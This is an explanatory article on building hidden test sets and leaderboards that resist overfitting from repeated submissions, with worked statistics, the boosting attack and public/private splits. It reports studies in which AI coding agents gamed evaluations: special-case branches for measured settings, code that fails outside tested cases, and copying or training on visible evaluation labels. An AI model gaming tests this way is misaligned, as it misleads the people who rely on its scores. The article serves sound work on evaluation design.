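# Designing hidden test sets that withstand repeated submission by automated optimizers

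## What repeated submission does to a hidden test score

Machine learning contests and benchmarks usually rank entries on hidden data. The organizer gathers examples with known answers, publishes some for training, and keeps the answers to the rest secret. An entrant (a person, a team or an AI agent) submits a model, a program or a list of predictions. The organizer scores the submission against the secret answers and sends back a number, such as the share of items it got right. The entrant then changes something and submits again. Kaggle, which was founded in 2010 and made this format popular, shows the scores on a public leaderboard while a contest runs.

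A query is any scoring that returns something to the entrant. The score from the first query is an unbiased estimate of how the candidate would do on fresh data of the same kind, because the entrant built the candidate without knowing the hidden answers. In later queries, once the hidden data has influenced which candidate the entrant submits, the score can exceed what that candidate would get on fresh data. This excess is overfitting to the hidden set. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes contests in which the public score keeps rising while the model gets no better.

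A hidden test score can overstate an entrant's true performance for three reasons. The entrant may be lucky, since the top scorer among many candidates is usually one that the particular hidden items happened to suit. The entrant may learn something about the hidden answers from the replies to its submissions and use it in later candidates. Or the organizer may have left the labels, or something that lets a program recognize the test cases, where the entrant can use them directly. A defense against one of these problems often doesn't prevent the others. For example, allowing fewer queries won't help if the entrant can read a file that contains the answers.

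### Luck in picking the best of many

Suppose the hidden set has 5,000 items and a candidate's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over an unlimited supply of fresh items, is 80%. Its score on the hidden set will be a little above or below 80%, depending on which items the organizer drew. The typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5,000), or about 0.57 percentage points.

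Suppose an entrant submits many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Each candidate has a true accuracy of exactly 80% and makes its mistakes independently of the others. The highest of 10 independent normal draws lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best of 10 candidates overstates its true accuracy by about 0.9 points. The average overstatement grows to 2.51 standard errors (about 1.4 points) with 100 candidates, 3.24 (1.8 points) with 1,000 and 3.85 (2.2 points) with 10,000.

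That growth is slow, roughly proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 adds less than half a point. Adding hidden data helps more, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. Using 20,000 items instead of 5,000 would halve every figure. Two points is still enough to reorder a ranking whose leaders are within half a point of each other.

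Real candidates differ in quality, so luck accounts for only part of the winner's lead. Suppose the candidates' true accuracies average 80% with a standard deviation of 0.57 points, the same as the measurement error. The top scorer among 1,000 such candidates will score about 2.6 points above average, and half of that lead will disappear on fresh data. The entrant also gives up about half a point of true accuracy, because the chosen candidate is truly 1.3 points above average while the best of the 1,000 is 1.8 points above. This shortfall is the selection gap, which a contest organizer can measure on the final set, the hidden data used only for the closing ranking.

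*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments with AI agents on a benchmark of past Kaggle contests. The agents would have won medals in 9 to 13 percentage points more of their runs if they had picked their final submission by its test score instead of the validation score that guided their search. This gap was usually called overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then fixed the data splits, hid the labels from the agents and scored every candidate outside the agents' reach. They concluded that the gap had come from noisy evaluation, including program bugs and lucky random splits, and not from agents memorizing the data, which would mean that luck caused most of it.

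### Learning from the replies

The best-of-many calculation assumes that the entrant chose all the candidates before seeing any score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from a standard guarantee for this case. With k candidates and n hidden items, the probability that any score differs from its true value by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). The margin of error therefore scales as √(log k / n). With 5,000 items and 10,000 fixed candidates, all the scores are within 3.6 percentage points of their true values with 95% confidence.

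The guarantee does not cover adaptive submissions, which the entrant chooses in light of earlier replies. In the worst case, their error grows like √(k/n), with k where the guarantee has log k. Blum and Hardt use what they call the boosting attack to show how little an entrant needs to reach the worst case. In a simple example, the test set has n hidden yes-or-no labels, half of each kind.

1. The entrant writes k lists of n labels by flipping coins, without looking at the data.
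2. The entrant submits every list and notes the score. Each comes out close to 50%, a little above or below by chance.
3. The entrant keeps the lists that scored at least half and throws the rest away.
4. For each item, the entrant takes the majority vote of the kept lists, and submits the result as one last list.

In a slightly stronger variant of step 3, the entrant flips every label in any list that scored below half, which turns a 49% list into a 51% list, and then keeps all the lists.

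With 4,000 labels, the accuracy of a list of coin flips differs from 50% by 0.63 points on average. After the entrant flips the lists that scored below half, each list therefore has a 50.63% chance of being right about any given hidden item. A single list is nearly useless, but over k lists the expected surplus of right votes over wrong ones grows in proportion to k, while the random scatter of the vote grows only with √k. For k = 1,000, the surplus is about 12.6 and the scatter about 31.6, a ratio of 0.4. In general, the ratio is 0.8√(k/n), where n is the number of labels, and the final majority-vote list scores about Φ(0.8√(k/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For n = 4,000 and k = 1,000, that is about 66%. If the entrant discards the low-scoring lists instead of flipping them, half as many votes remain, the factor drops from 0.8 to 0.56, and the score is 61%.

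On any item outside the 4,000 the last list is still a coin flip. Its true accuracy is 50% in every row below.

| Coin-flip lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote, discarding | Majority vote, flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.2% | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 65.5% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% | 89.6% |

The columns use the same lists and the same replies, but an entrant who picks the best of 1,000 lists gains 2.6 points by luck, and one who combines them gains more than 15. The entrant fixed the first 1,000 lists in advance, so only the last list, which combines them, depends on the replies. That one adaptive step is enough to break the guarantee, because the last list could have been any of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different votes, depending on which lists scored above half, and a bound that counts only 1,000 candidates leaves out nearly all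 of them.

The attack uses one bit from each reply, whether the score is above or below half. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, derives the same √(k/n) growth for a search loop that returns only one bit per round. Blum and Hardt prove that their version of the attack still works when every reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. They also ran it on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which formed the feedback set, which produces the scores entrants see during the contest. The entrant did not have to know which labels were in that set. On a simulated leaderboard with scores rounded to five decimals, as on Kaggle, the final list of guesses got a strongly biased score, but it stayed at chance on the other 8,000 labels. Blum and Hardt propose a rule called the Ladder, which shows a new score only when it beats the best so far by a set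 margin. Under this rule, the same number of submissions produced only a small bias.

Majority voting works just as well when the submissions are built from real systems instead of coin flips. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked snapshots of four language-model benchmarks with random routers, each of which sends every question to one of two good models. They then combined the routers by majority vote. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, and the only feedback was each new overall record. The 90th-percentile gap between scores on the reused data and on held-out data averaged 4.1 points across the four benchmarks. In 49% of trials the attacker was a false winner, ranking first on the reused data but not on the held-out data. That rate ranged from under 1% on one benchmark to 76% on another.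 Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development runs into the same weakness.

Forbidding adaptation would restore the simple guarantee. Scientists do this when they pre-register an experiment, writing down the whole procedure before they see any data. Google Research considers this too restrictive for most modern data analysis. In a contest, it would also defeat much of the purpose of a leaderboard, which is to let entrants find out what works.

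### Why similar candidates inflate less

Repeated submission has mostly not caused worst-case overfitting in ordinary contests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over one hundred Kaggle contests. One reason is that entrants' submissions resemble one another.

Two candidates that get exactly the same items right will get the same score on any hidden set, so submitting the second gives the entrant no extra chance of a lucky score. Two candidates' scores can differ only through items that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the earlier candidates, with 80% accuracy on 5,000 items, make independent errors, two of them are both right or both wrong on 68% of items (0.8² + 0.2²) and differ on 32%. The best score among 1,000 candidates is then 1.8 points too high. If instead every pair agrees on 85% of items and differs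 on 15%, this inflation is multiplied by √(15/32), about 0.68, and falls to 1.3 points. At 95% agreement it falls to 0.7 points.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured the 85% agreement by comparing 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. Independent errors would have given an average agreement of 62%. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%. With 50,000 test images, the usual bound lets an organizer score about 257,000 fixed models and keep every score within one percentage point of the true value, with 95% confidence. A bound that accounts for the models' similarity allows about four times as many.

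The effect also held under automated search, at least in 2019. Mania and colleagues ran a neural architecture search, a program that proposes and tests network designs automatically, on a smaller image benchmark. Its 20 highest-scoring designs had an average accuracy of 96.9% and agreed on 97.6% of items, compared with the 94% expected if their errors were independent. Blum and Hardt saw something similar in a Kaggle contest on photo quality with 1,785 scored submissions. When they repeatedly split the private data at random, the scores of the top 50 tended to rise and fall together.

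The theory is weaker for adaptive entrants. Mania and colleagues show that the √(k/n) error can fall to roughly √(√k/n), but only if a small number of representative candidates can stand in for everything the entrant might have submitted. This condition depends on entrants' habits, and the organizer cannot enforce it. The coin-flip lists in the boosting attack agree with each other on only half the items. An agent whose instructions reward variety among its candidates will also lose some of this protection, even if it does not intend to cheat.

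### Labels and test cases left in view

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, show that AI research agents overfit a validation set more easily when they can read its examples than when they see only scores. They gave agents eight tasks, from census tables to language modeling, and let them search for up to several hundred rounds against a validation set. When the agents received only a score for each model, validation scores stayed close to scores on untouched data on all eight tasks. They then let agents read the validation examples and told them to maximize validation accuracy at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples.

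The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access, because the instructions changed too, and on several tasks the researchers also shrank the validation set or added label noise to reward memorizing. Most of the validation sets held between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, and at that size the arithmetic above predicts very little inflation from luck over a few hundred rounds of similar candidates. The reassuring half of the result therefore shouldn't be extended to a hidden set of 100 items or to an agent that makes 10,000 queries.

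An agent can also exploit test cases it recognizes, even without seeing their answers. Gallego had three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) write fast programs for graphics processors. In each round the model proposed a program, the test harness timed it on a few known configurations, and the program replaced the previous best if it scored higher. The programs could read the configuration's parameters while running. Nobody asked the models to game the test, and the task description specified code that worked for any parameters. Of the 53 programs that beat the starting version on the known configurations, 16 did not keep the gain on a configuration never measured during the search.

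In one case, Opus 4.7 wrote a special fast path for a parameter value of 2, which all the measured configurations shared. The program ran 8.1 times as fast as the original when the value was 2, but only 0.9 times as fast when it was 3. An audit attributed nine of the 16 failures to this kind of special treatment, two to code that gave wrong results outside the measured cases, and three to strategies that suited only the measured data. The other two were harmless, because the hardware left no room for a speedup on the new configuration. So 30% is the rate of failed transfer, and the rate of failures that exploited the test cases is somewhat lower. Gallego's count also leaves out a few programs that passed only because the task description revealed the held-out configuration.

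### Cheap candidates and scarce hidden data

AI agents matter here mainly because they make candidates easy to produce. NVIDIA's developer blog reports that in March 2026, three language-model agents wrote over 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments on the way to first place in a Kaggle playground contest to predict which customers would leave a telecom company. It says the winning entry stacked 150 models chosen from 850. Computing power still limits the number of candidates when each takes hours to train. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent that waits for each experiment to finish produces about 1 to 20 candidates a day on heavy tasks, but running eight graphics processors in parallel multiplied the rate by about eight.

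How much extra submissions inflate the score depends on how the optimizer uses them. In the 5,000-item example, choosing the best of ten times as many candidates adds about half a point or less through luck. Using ten times as many returned scores to build a majority vote roughly triples the inflation, until the score approaches its ceiling.

People still have to collect hidden test data, check the answers and keep it all secret, and each score returned makes the data slightly less useful. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of ARC Prize, a contest on abstract reasoning puzzles, which by 2024 had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If 10,000 candidates had each had a true accuracy of 30% and made errors independently, the best would have scored about 48% by luck alone. The real entries surely made more similar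 errors and differed in accuracy, so this figure illustrates how large the effect of luck could be and does not estimate what happened. The contest's organizers acknowledged a risk of overfitting.

An organizer can intervene at several points in the loop of submission and reply:

- Hide the test inputs and anything that identifies them as well as the labels, and collect enough items to keep luck and leakage small.
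- Split the hidden data into a feedback set for scores during the contest and a final set for the closing ranking.
- Cap the number of queries, or delay the replies.
- Put less into each reply, by rounding scores, reporting only clear improvements as the Ladder does, or sending back a single bit.
- Report one overall score in place of a separate score for every task.
- Hold the final round on fresh data, collected after submissions close.
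- Run a code competition, where entrants submit programs and the organizer runs them on data the entrants never see.
- Attack the design before the contest opens, and audit the winners after it ends.

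## Deciding what to hide and how much data it takes

An organizer has to decide how a hidden set should differ from the data entrants can see before deciding how large it should be. The hidden set may hold new examples from the same source, larger or smaller problems, settings, people or machines that don't appear in the published data, or records from a later date. Scores can differ widely between these kinds of hidden data.

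*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers trained 112 configurations of a sensor model under each of three data splits. Median precision, roughly the share of the model's predictions that were right, was 0.992 when the test data were a random sample. It fell to 0.797 on devices not seen in training and to 0.532 on new people.

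A contest can tolerate scores that are inflated equally for everyone, because the ranking stays the same. In the sensor data, the ranking changed too. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, those with higher scores tended to do worse on new devices (rank correlation −0.56) and new people (−0.65). An organizer who ranked these configurations on a random hidden sample would probably have chosen a poor winner.

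Predicting ad clicks is a milder example. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compares three models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUCs were 0.746 to 0.757 on a random split and about 0.014 lower on the nearest later day, and the three models kept their order. With a second training window, the nearest-day AUCs were about as high as the random-split ones had been. How much a random split overstates a model's AUC on later days therefore depends on the days involved, so an organizer can't correct for it by subtracting a constant.

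### Later dates and familiar units

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured how well improvements made by AI agents carry over to data from a later year. Each agent received a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and could run 40 experiments to improve it. The training data were 100,000 flights from 2005. The agents could check their work on 100,000 labeled flights from 2006, and their programs were scored on a million other 2006 flights that no agent saw. On a million flights from 2007, the finished programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting program.

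A larger hidden set would not have revealed this. With a million flights, random sampling changes the AUC by about 0.0005, while the runs differed from each other by 0.01 to 0.04. The agents had tuned their programs on 2006 flights, so testing on more flights from that year could not show how much of the gain was specific to it.

Market data raise the same problem, because a randomly chosen hidden day usually has published days on both sides of it. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a six-month record of AI trading agents, includes a rule against random splits because information leaks between neighboring periods. It recommends holding out whole windows of time instead. *Quant-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that design trading strategies, splits its data chronologically. Agents do their research on Chinese share prices from 2022 and 2023, and the organizers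 keep the 2024 data hidden.

The same 3,042 stocks appear in both periods of that benchmark, so the final score tests performance in a new year but not on new companies. That suits a strategy meant to trade those stocks, but it would be a mistake where the winner has to handle new cases. In *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026), 75% of the loans in a mortgage dataset had records on both sides of a split by date, and the score gap associated with this overlap remained after the split. In vessel data, the researchers could not distinguish the gap from zero. An organizer who cares about both later dates and new borrowers has to hold out both.

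The hidden test data should differ from the released data in the same way as the data the winning model will be used on. But if that difference is a demanding one, even a large test set may not be enough to measure how much performance varies. A million flights from 2007, for example, cover only one year, so they can't show how much performance varies from year to year.

### Programs that recognize the test settings

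When entrants submit code, the organizer often hides a setting, such as a problem size or a parameter value, instead of a sample of ordinary examples. Gallego studied this design with the graphics-processor programs described earlier, where 16 of 53 improvements failed to carry over to a hidden setting. Ten of the 22 tasks came from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. Each task had one hidden setting and a few measured ones, usually three.

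The model saw detailed results for every measured setting after each round. A program's score was the geometric mean, over those settings, of the fraction of the hardware's maximum speed it reached. If any output was wrong, the score was zero. After the last round, the harness ran the surviving program once on the hidden setting. A run counted as a win if the program was at least 5% faster than the starting version on the measured settings.

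Gallego sorts the failures into four kinds. In the most common one, the model tunes the code for the measured settings and leaves slow code for the rest. The program by Claude Opus 4.7 that was fast only for a parameter value of 2 had this structure, with the working code replaced here by comments:

```
uint d = d_deg;     // read the parameter at run time
if (d == 2u) {
    // hand-tuned code: three multiplications per pair
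} else {
    // general code, never improved; d = 3 ends up here
}
```

The task description forbade compiling parameter values into the program. Opus obeyed the rule by having the program read the value at run time, but it also wrote a branch that had the effect the rule was meant to prevent.

This failure can also occur without any branch. In another task, Opus rewrote a multiplication routine that the program copies into several places. The program ran 2.1 times as fast as the original in the measured settings, which used three copies per thread. The hidden setting used 15 copies, which overflowed the processor's fast local storage and slowed the program to about a third of the original speed. Opus never mentioned the hidden mode in its recorded reasoning.

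A second kind of failure produces wrong answers. For a statistical simulation, Opus wrote special code for the three measured settings (8, 16 and 32 dimensions) and used the 32-dimension code for every other case. The program was 10.6 times as fast on the measured settings but gave wrong answers on the hidden one, which had 24 dimensions.

The third kind comes from the organizer's mistake. Three of the cryptography task descriptions revealed the hidden setting, and some of the winning programs contained a branch written for that setting. Those programs passed the final check, so they are not among the 16 failures.

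In the fourth kind, the program relies on a statistical property of the measured data rather than identifying a setting. One task sorts points into buckets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's program gave each bucket to a single worker, which was fast on the measured data because the points were spread evenly. In the hidden data, a few buckets received most of the points, and the program's speedup fell from 6.9 times to 1.02 times because one worker had to process the crowded buckets alone.

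These results come from one chip, an Apple M1 Pro, with one search of 10 to 15 rounds for each combination of task and model, so the 30% failure rate is imprecise. Gallego repeated three of the Opus searches. The first produced a program that transferred as well as before. The second produced one that again ran at 0.89 times the original speed on the hidden setting, but through a different shortcut. The third found no improvement. An AI model classified the failures, and a second automated grader, which was not shown the first one's answers, gave the same classification in 15 of 21 cases. The two matched in 18 of 21 cases on whether the program had gamed the test.

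The failures also show that a final check has to measure speed as well as correctness. Eight of the nine programs with neglected general code gave correct answers on the hidden setting but were slower than the program they replaced, so a check for correctness alone would have passed all eight. A text search for branches that test parameter values is easy to run and finds the explicit cases before any hidden run, but it would have missed the multiplication routine.

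### Hidden settings that a model can guess

To find out how much the disclosures mattered, Gallego reran the three affected tasks with all three models, once with the original description and once with the hidden setting removed from it. Four of the nine winning programs had a branch for the hidden setting that depended on the disclosure when the models saw the original description, and none did when the setting was removed. The clearest case was a task that used arithmetic modulo a prime, and its description listed the two possible primes. GPT-5.5's program ran 2.31 times as fast as the original program on the hidden prime when the description named it, and 0.68 times as fast when it didn't.

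The overall pass rate rose only from seven of nine programs to eight of nine, which means little with one run per combination. In some tasks the hidden setting used nearly the same computation as the measured settings, so a general program did well without a special branch.

Removing the text did not always keep the setting secret. In a task to compute chains of cryptographic hashes, GPT-5.5 wrote code for the hidden output length of 32 bytes without being told it, because 32 bytes is a standard length. It tuned the code for every length the code covered, so the program was a real improvement. But a program tuned only for the standard values could have passed the same way.

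Gallego's rule is to treat any setting from a short public list as already known to the entrant. This kind of cryptography commonly uses a handful of standard primes, so a program can cover the whole list with a branch for each. A final check on one of these primes tests the model's recall of the standards and gives little evidence of whether the program works in general.

A problem size can be much harder to guess. Suppose the organizer draws it from about 100,000 roughly equally likely values, and the program has special code for 128 of them. The chance of drawing one of those 128 is about 0.13%. Gallego also proves a limit for a pool of N hidden settings. If a program has special code for at most L values, and each value has probability at most p, the expected inflation of the score is at most 2σL√(p/N), where σ is the most that special treatment can shift the score on one setting. With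 L = 128, p = 1/100,000 and N = 2,048, the limit is 0.018σ. A simulated attack on a guessable list, with the same number of settings, inflated the score by about 0.14σ.

Round numbers are a poor choice for hidden sizes, even when the range is wide. Two of the hidden grid sizes, 192 and 1,536, exposed specialized programs because the models had prepared for powers of two and neither size is one.

The limit applies only to programs that name individual values. A program can also divide a wide range into a few bins and treat each bin differently. In Gallego's simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, an attack using bins inflated the score more than 40 times as much as one that named single values. A secret problem size also doesn't reveal a program that relies on evenly spread data. The organizer needs hidden data with different statistics to detect such a program, as in the bucket task.

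### Labels in the agent's workspace

An agent that can open a file of test answers can use them without recognizing the test data. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested what coding agents do when they have this access. They adapted 34 machine learning tasks, mostly from Kaggle contests, and gave each agent a workspace with training data and a public evaluation file that included its labels. They kept a private evaluation set hidden. After each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and asked for a better one.

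Across 13 agents, 403 of 1,326 runs used the public labels as a shortcut to a higher score. This happened on every task and with 12 of the 13 agents. The agent copied the labels into its predictions in about half of the offending rounds and trained a model on them in nearly half, sometimes doing both in the same round. In a smaller trial with 200 public and 200 private examples, all ten runs reached 100% accuracy on the public file, while average accuracy on the private file stayed near 81%.

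Stronger pressure from the user brought the first offense forward from about round 20 to round 4 on average. An explicit ban in the instructions cut the share of offending runs from 100% to 8.3% in the settings where Chen and colleagues tested it. That rate is still high for a contest, because an entrant who launches ten independent runs has a 58% chance that at least one breaks the rule, and a ranking by public score would put that run first.

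The flight-delay study shows the same effect of ranking. Its rules allowed agents to train only on the training file, but 10 of the 312 runs in its main experiment broke the data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Excluding those 10 runs lowered the best AUC from 0.829 to 0.770.

Those were scores on the million hidden flights, which the offending agents had never seen. The labeled evaluation file and the hidden flights both came from 2006, so training on the file gave the programs useful data from the right year. A hidden set exposes copied labels when copying doesn't help on new items, but it can reward the use of forbidden data that does help. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the offenders by tracing how each finished program used the labels and the data it was scoring, and checked every suspicious case by reading the code.

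Gallego concludes from the graphics programs that rules in the task description don't help, but Chen and colleagues' ban worked. These results seem to conflict because the two studies tested different rules. Gallego's rules forbade one way of writing the code but allowed an equivalent one, and Gallego never told the models not to favor the measured settings. Chen and colleagues banned the shortcut itself. Neither result justifies leaving the labels where agents can reach them. Removing the labels has few drawbacks, and the organizer can compute the scores outside the workspace, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues did. Agents that need labeled examples to find bugs can use part of the training data, as long as the organizer gives no weight to their score on it.

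### The smallest useful final set

Once optimizers cannot access the labels, the organizer can work out how many items the final ranking needs. If exactly one of two candidates is right on a fraction d of the items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(d/N), where N is the number of items. The organizer needs N = 4d/δ² for a true lead of δ to be twice the standard error.

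With d = 15%, the figure for the ImageNet classifiers discussed earlier, detecting a lead of one percentage point requires 6,000 items, and half a point requires 24,000. If two candidates with 80% accuracy make independent errors, d is 32%, and detecting a half-point lead requires about 51,000 items. Even with d = 15%, a set of 5,000 items can't resolve leads smaller than about 1.1 points.

These figures assume that the items are independent, and related items count for less. In the record of trading agents, error margins calculated from individual positions were about 2.5 times too narrow, because positions opened on the same day depend on the same market movements. Because error margins shrink with the square root of the number of items, those 10,000 positions would give about as much precision as 1,600 independent ones. Similarly, timing a program 30 times on the same setting makes that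 measurement more precise but does not add a setting.

The calculation applies to a final test set that the organizer uses once, on candidates chosen without it. If the same items also provide scores during the search, the organizer has to account for what those scores can reveal.

### Counting leaked bits

The number of bits a reply can leak depends on how many different replies were possible. A reply of "better" or "not better" carries at most one bit, and a reply with 1,024 possible values carries at most ten. Accuracy on 5,000 items can take 5,001 values, so an exact score carries at most 12.3 bits, however many decimals the leaderboard shows.

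Gallego gives the following margin of error for hidden data that an entrant queries repeatedly:

r = B√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N))

B is the range of the score, which is 100 percentage points for accuracy. N is the number of hidden items, and k is the total number of leaked bits, not the number of candidates as in the earlier formulas. β is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, for example 5%. With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's score on the hidden set exceeds its true value by more than r. This includes the final candidate, which the entrant chooses after seeing every reply.

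The proof counts the candidates that the entrant could possibly produce:

1. Fix the entrant's method in advance, including the results of any coin flips it will use. The first candidate is then the same whatever the hidden data contain.
2. Suppose that each reply is one bit. The second candidate can depend only on the first reply, so there are two possibilities for it. There are four for the third, and 2ᵏ for the candidate that the entrant picks after k replies. Altogether there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ possible candidates, which is less than 2ᵏ⁺¹.
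3. The entrant's method determines this whole list before the organizer draws the hidden data. For any one candidate on it, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the score is too high by more than r with probability at most exp(−2Nr²/B²).
4. The chance that this happens to any candidate on the list is therefore at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ · exp(−2Nr²/B²). Setting this equal to β and solving for r gives the formula.

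The replies determine which candidates on the list the entrant submits, but they can't add new ones. The proof therefore holds whatever the entrant's strategy or intentions. Replies with more than two possible values make the list grow faster, but the limit is the same when the replies are counted in bits.

For 1,000 one-bit replies on 5,000 items with β = 5%, the expression under the root is (1,001 × 0.693 + 3.0)/10,000, or about 0.070, so the margin is 26 percentage points. The table gives the margin in percentage points for other cases.

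| One-bit replies | 1,000 items | 5,000 items | 50,000 items | 500,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 19 | 8.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 59 | 26 | 8.3 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | no guarantee | 83 | 26 | 8.3 |

Ten times as many replies require about ten times as many items to keep the same margin. For a margin of one point, each extra bit requires roughly 3,500 hidden items, so 1,000 bits require about 3.5 million. For a margin of five points, each bit requires about 140 items. An agent can produce another thousand queries far faster than an organizer can collect and label the extra items needed, so enlarging the hidden set can't be the only defense.

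The 26-point margin is a worst-case guarantee. An entrant who set out to exploit the replies could get fairly close to it. With 1,000 one-bit replies on 5,000 labels, the majority vote of coin-flip lists would overstate its accuracy by about 14 points. Ordinary searches inflate scores much less, as in the score-only runs by Bertran, Roth and Wu. An organizer who expected 26 points of inflation in every contest would reject designs that work well in practice.

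The guarantee also has two conditions that you can't check by counting bits. First, the replies must be the entrant's only source of information about the hidden data, so a label file in the workspace or a setting named in the task description invalidates the calculation. Second, the hidden items must be random draws from the population the organizer cares about, so a margin calculated for flights from 2006 doesn't apply to flights from 2007.

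Gallego's own tasks had three measured settings, far too few for any guarantee. Ten rounds with one-bit replies would need about 530 for a margin of 0.1 of the score range. The harness returned a full-precision speed for each setting, and at 64 bits per number, ten rounds would need about 67,000. The hidden setting avoids the leak because the harness uses it only after the search, but one setting is a very small sample. Even testing a finished program with no earlier replies takes about 150 randomly drawn settings for a margin of 0.1. A single hidden setting can reveal that a program fails, but a pass doesn't show that it works across the whole range.

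## Splitting hidden data into public and private parts

To keep information leaked through repeated scoring from affecting the final ranking, an organizer can divide the hidden items into a feedback set and a final set. In contests, these are called the public and private splits.

### One test file, two scores

On Kaggle, the usual routine is this:

1. The organizer shuffles the public and private items into one test file and releases it without labels.
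2. Entrants submit predictions for every item in the file.
3. Kaggle's server scores each submission on both parts but shows only the public score.
4. Before the deadline, each entrant nominates a small number of submissions.
5. After the deadline, Kaggle reveals the private scores, and the nominated submissions are ranked by them.

Kaggle introduced the split to stop entrants from using repeated submissions to reconstruct the test labels, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*. The shuffling hides which items count toward the public score. No reply depends on the private labels until step 5, so the replies reveal nothing about them before then. A single nominated entry therefore gets an unbiased private score whether the entrant made one public query or 10,000.

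The split protects the final ranking, but it doesn't help the entrant choose well in step 4. *Towards impactful challenges* (2023) describes an entrant who scheduled a program to resubmit slightly altered parameters five times a day, the platform's limit. The entrant finished first on the public leaderboard but seventh on the private one, because the submission with the best public score had been lucky.

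Luck is also a reason to keep the number of nominations small. Suppose an entrant's best private score counts, every candidate has a true accuracy of 80% with independent errors, and the private part has 7,000 items. The standard error of a score is then 0.48 points. An entrant would gain about 0.3 points by luck with two nominations, 0.7 with ten and 1.2 with a hundred. If every submission counted, an agent that made 1,000 of them would gain about 1.5 points without having a better model.

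### Public and private scores in 120 contests

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) used Kaggle's split to measure overfitting by human entrants. Entrants adapt to the public part and get no feedback from the private part, so overfitting should push public scores above private ones. The study covers 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Accuracy was the measure in 34 contests and AUC in 40, and the rest used one of three other measures.

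For the contests scored by accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues first plotted every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. With heavy overfitting, public accuracy would keep rising across submissions while private accuracy stayed the same. In 33 of the 34 contests, a line fitted to the points was close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal.

They then looked only at the top tenth of submissions by public accuracy, which had probably adapted most. In two of the four largest contests, the line still followed the diagonal. In the other two it was off by about one point, with public scores too high in one and too low in the other.

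The last check was whether chance could explain the gaps. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues kept the total number of mistakes fixed and calculated how often randomly splitting the test items into two parts of the actual sizes would produce a gap as large as the real one. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts, especially among the top tenth of submissions, and least common among entrants' first submissions. Overfitting would produce that order. But the submissions aren't independent evidence, because many resemble each other and all share one split. One of these contests also had nearly 200,000 test items, enough to make even a tiny gap unlikely to arise by chance.

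The evidence suggests some overfitting, but with little effect on scores. In most contests, the difference between public and private accuracy, averaged over all submissions, was within two points, and it was negative about as often as positive. In the photo-quality contest that Blum and Hardt studied, which had 3,600 public and 8,400 private items, the top 50 entries did slightly worse on the public part, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. Blum and Hardt attributed this to the public part having, by chance, a larger share of hard items.

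*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that entrants can easily overfit the public leaderboard. Its plots include the contests with the largest average gaps between public and private scores. Because these contests were chosen for their large gaps, the plots can show that such gaps occur, but not how common they are.

Roelofs and colleagues go beyond their data and question whether limits on test set reuse make machine learning more reliable. That doubt is reasonable for the entrants they studied. The largest accuracy contest drew about 35,000 submissions, but they came from many people, mostly honestly trying to build a better model. One agent can now make that many submissions, and the 2019 data don't show what happens when a single search adapts to the feedback from all of them.

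### Contests where the two parts disagreed

Some contests did have large gaps. Roelofs and colleagues read the data descriptions and forum discussions to find out why, and their appendices list the causes. These are some of the cases:

| Contest | Public items | Private items | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot surface detection | 852 | 853 | Different stretches of the time series went into each part |
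| Decoding brain recordings | 1,745 | 2,313 | Only seven people, with different people in each part |
| Text or non-text images | 90 | 210 | Too few items |
| ML month with KaKR | 209 | 209 | Too few items |
| Review sentiment, light version | 400 | 100 | Too few items |
| Exciting school projects | 11,193 | 33,579 | The split probably followed the projects' dates |
| Connectomics | 75,742 | 75,743 | Separate files showed which items were public |
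| Closed Stack Overflow questions | 0 | 81,686 | The public leaderboard showed the private scores |

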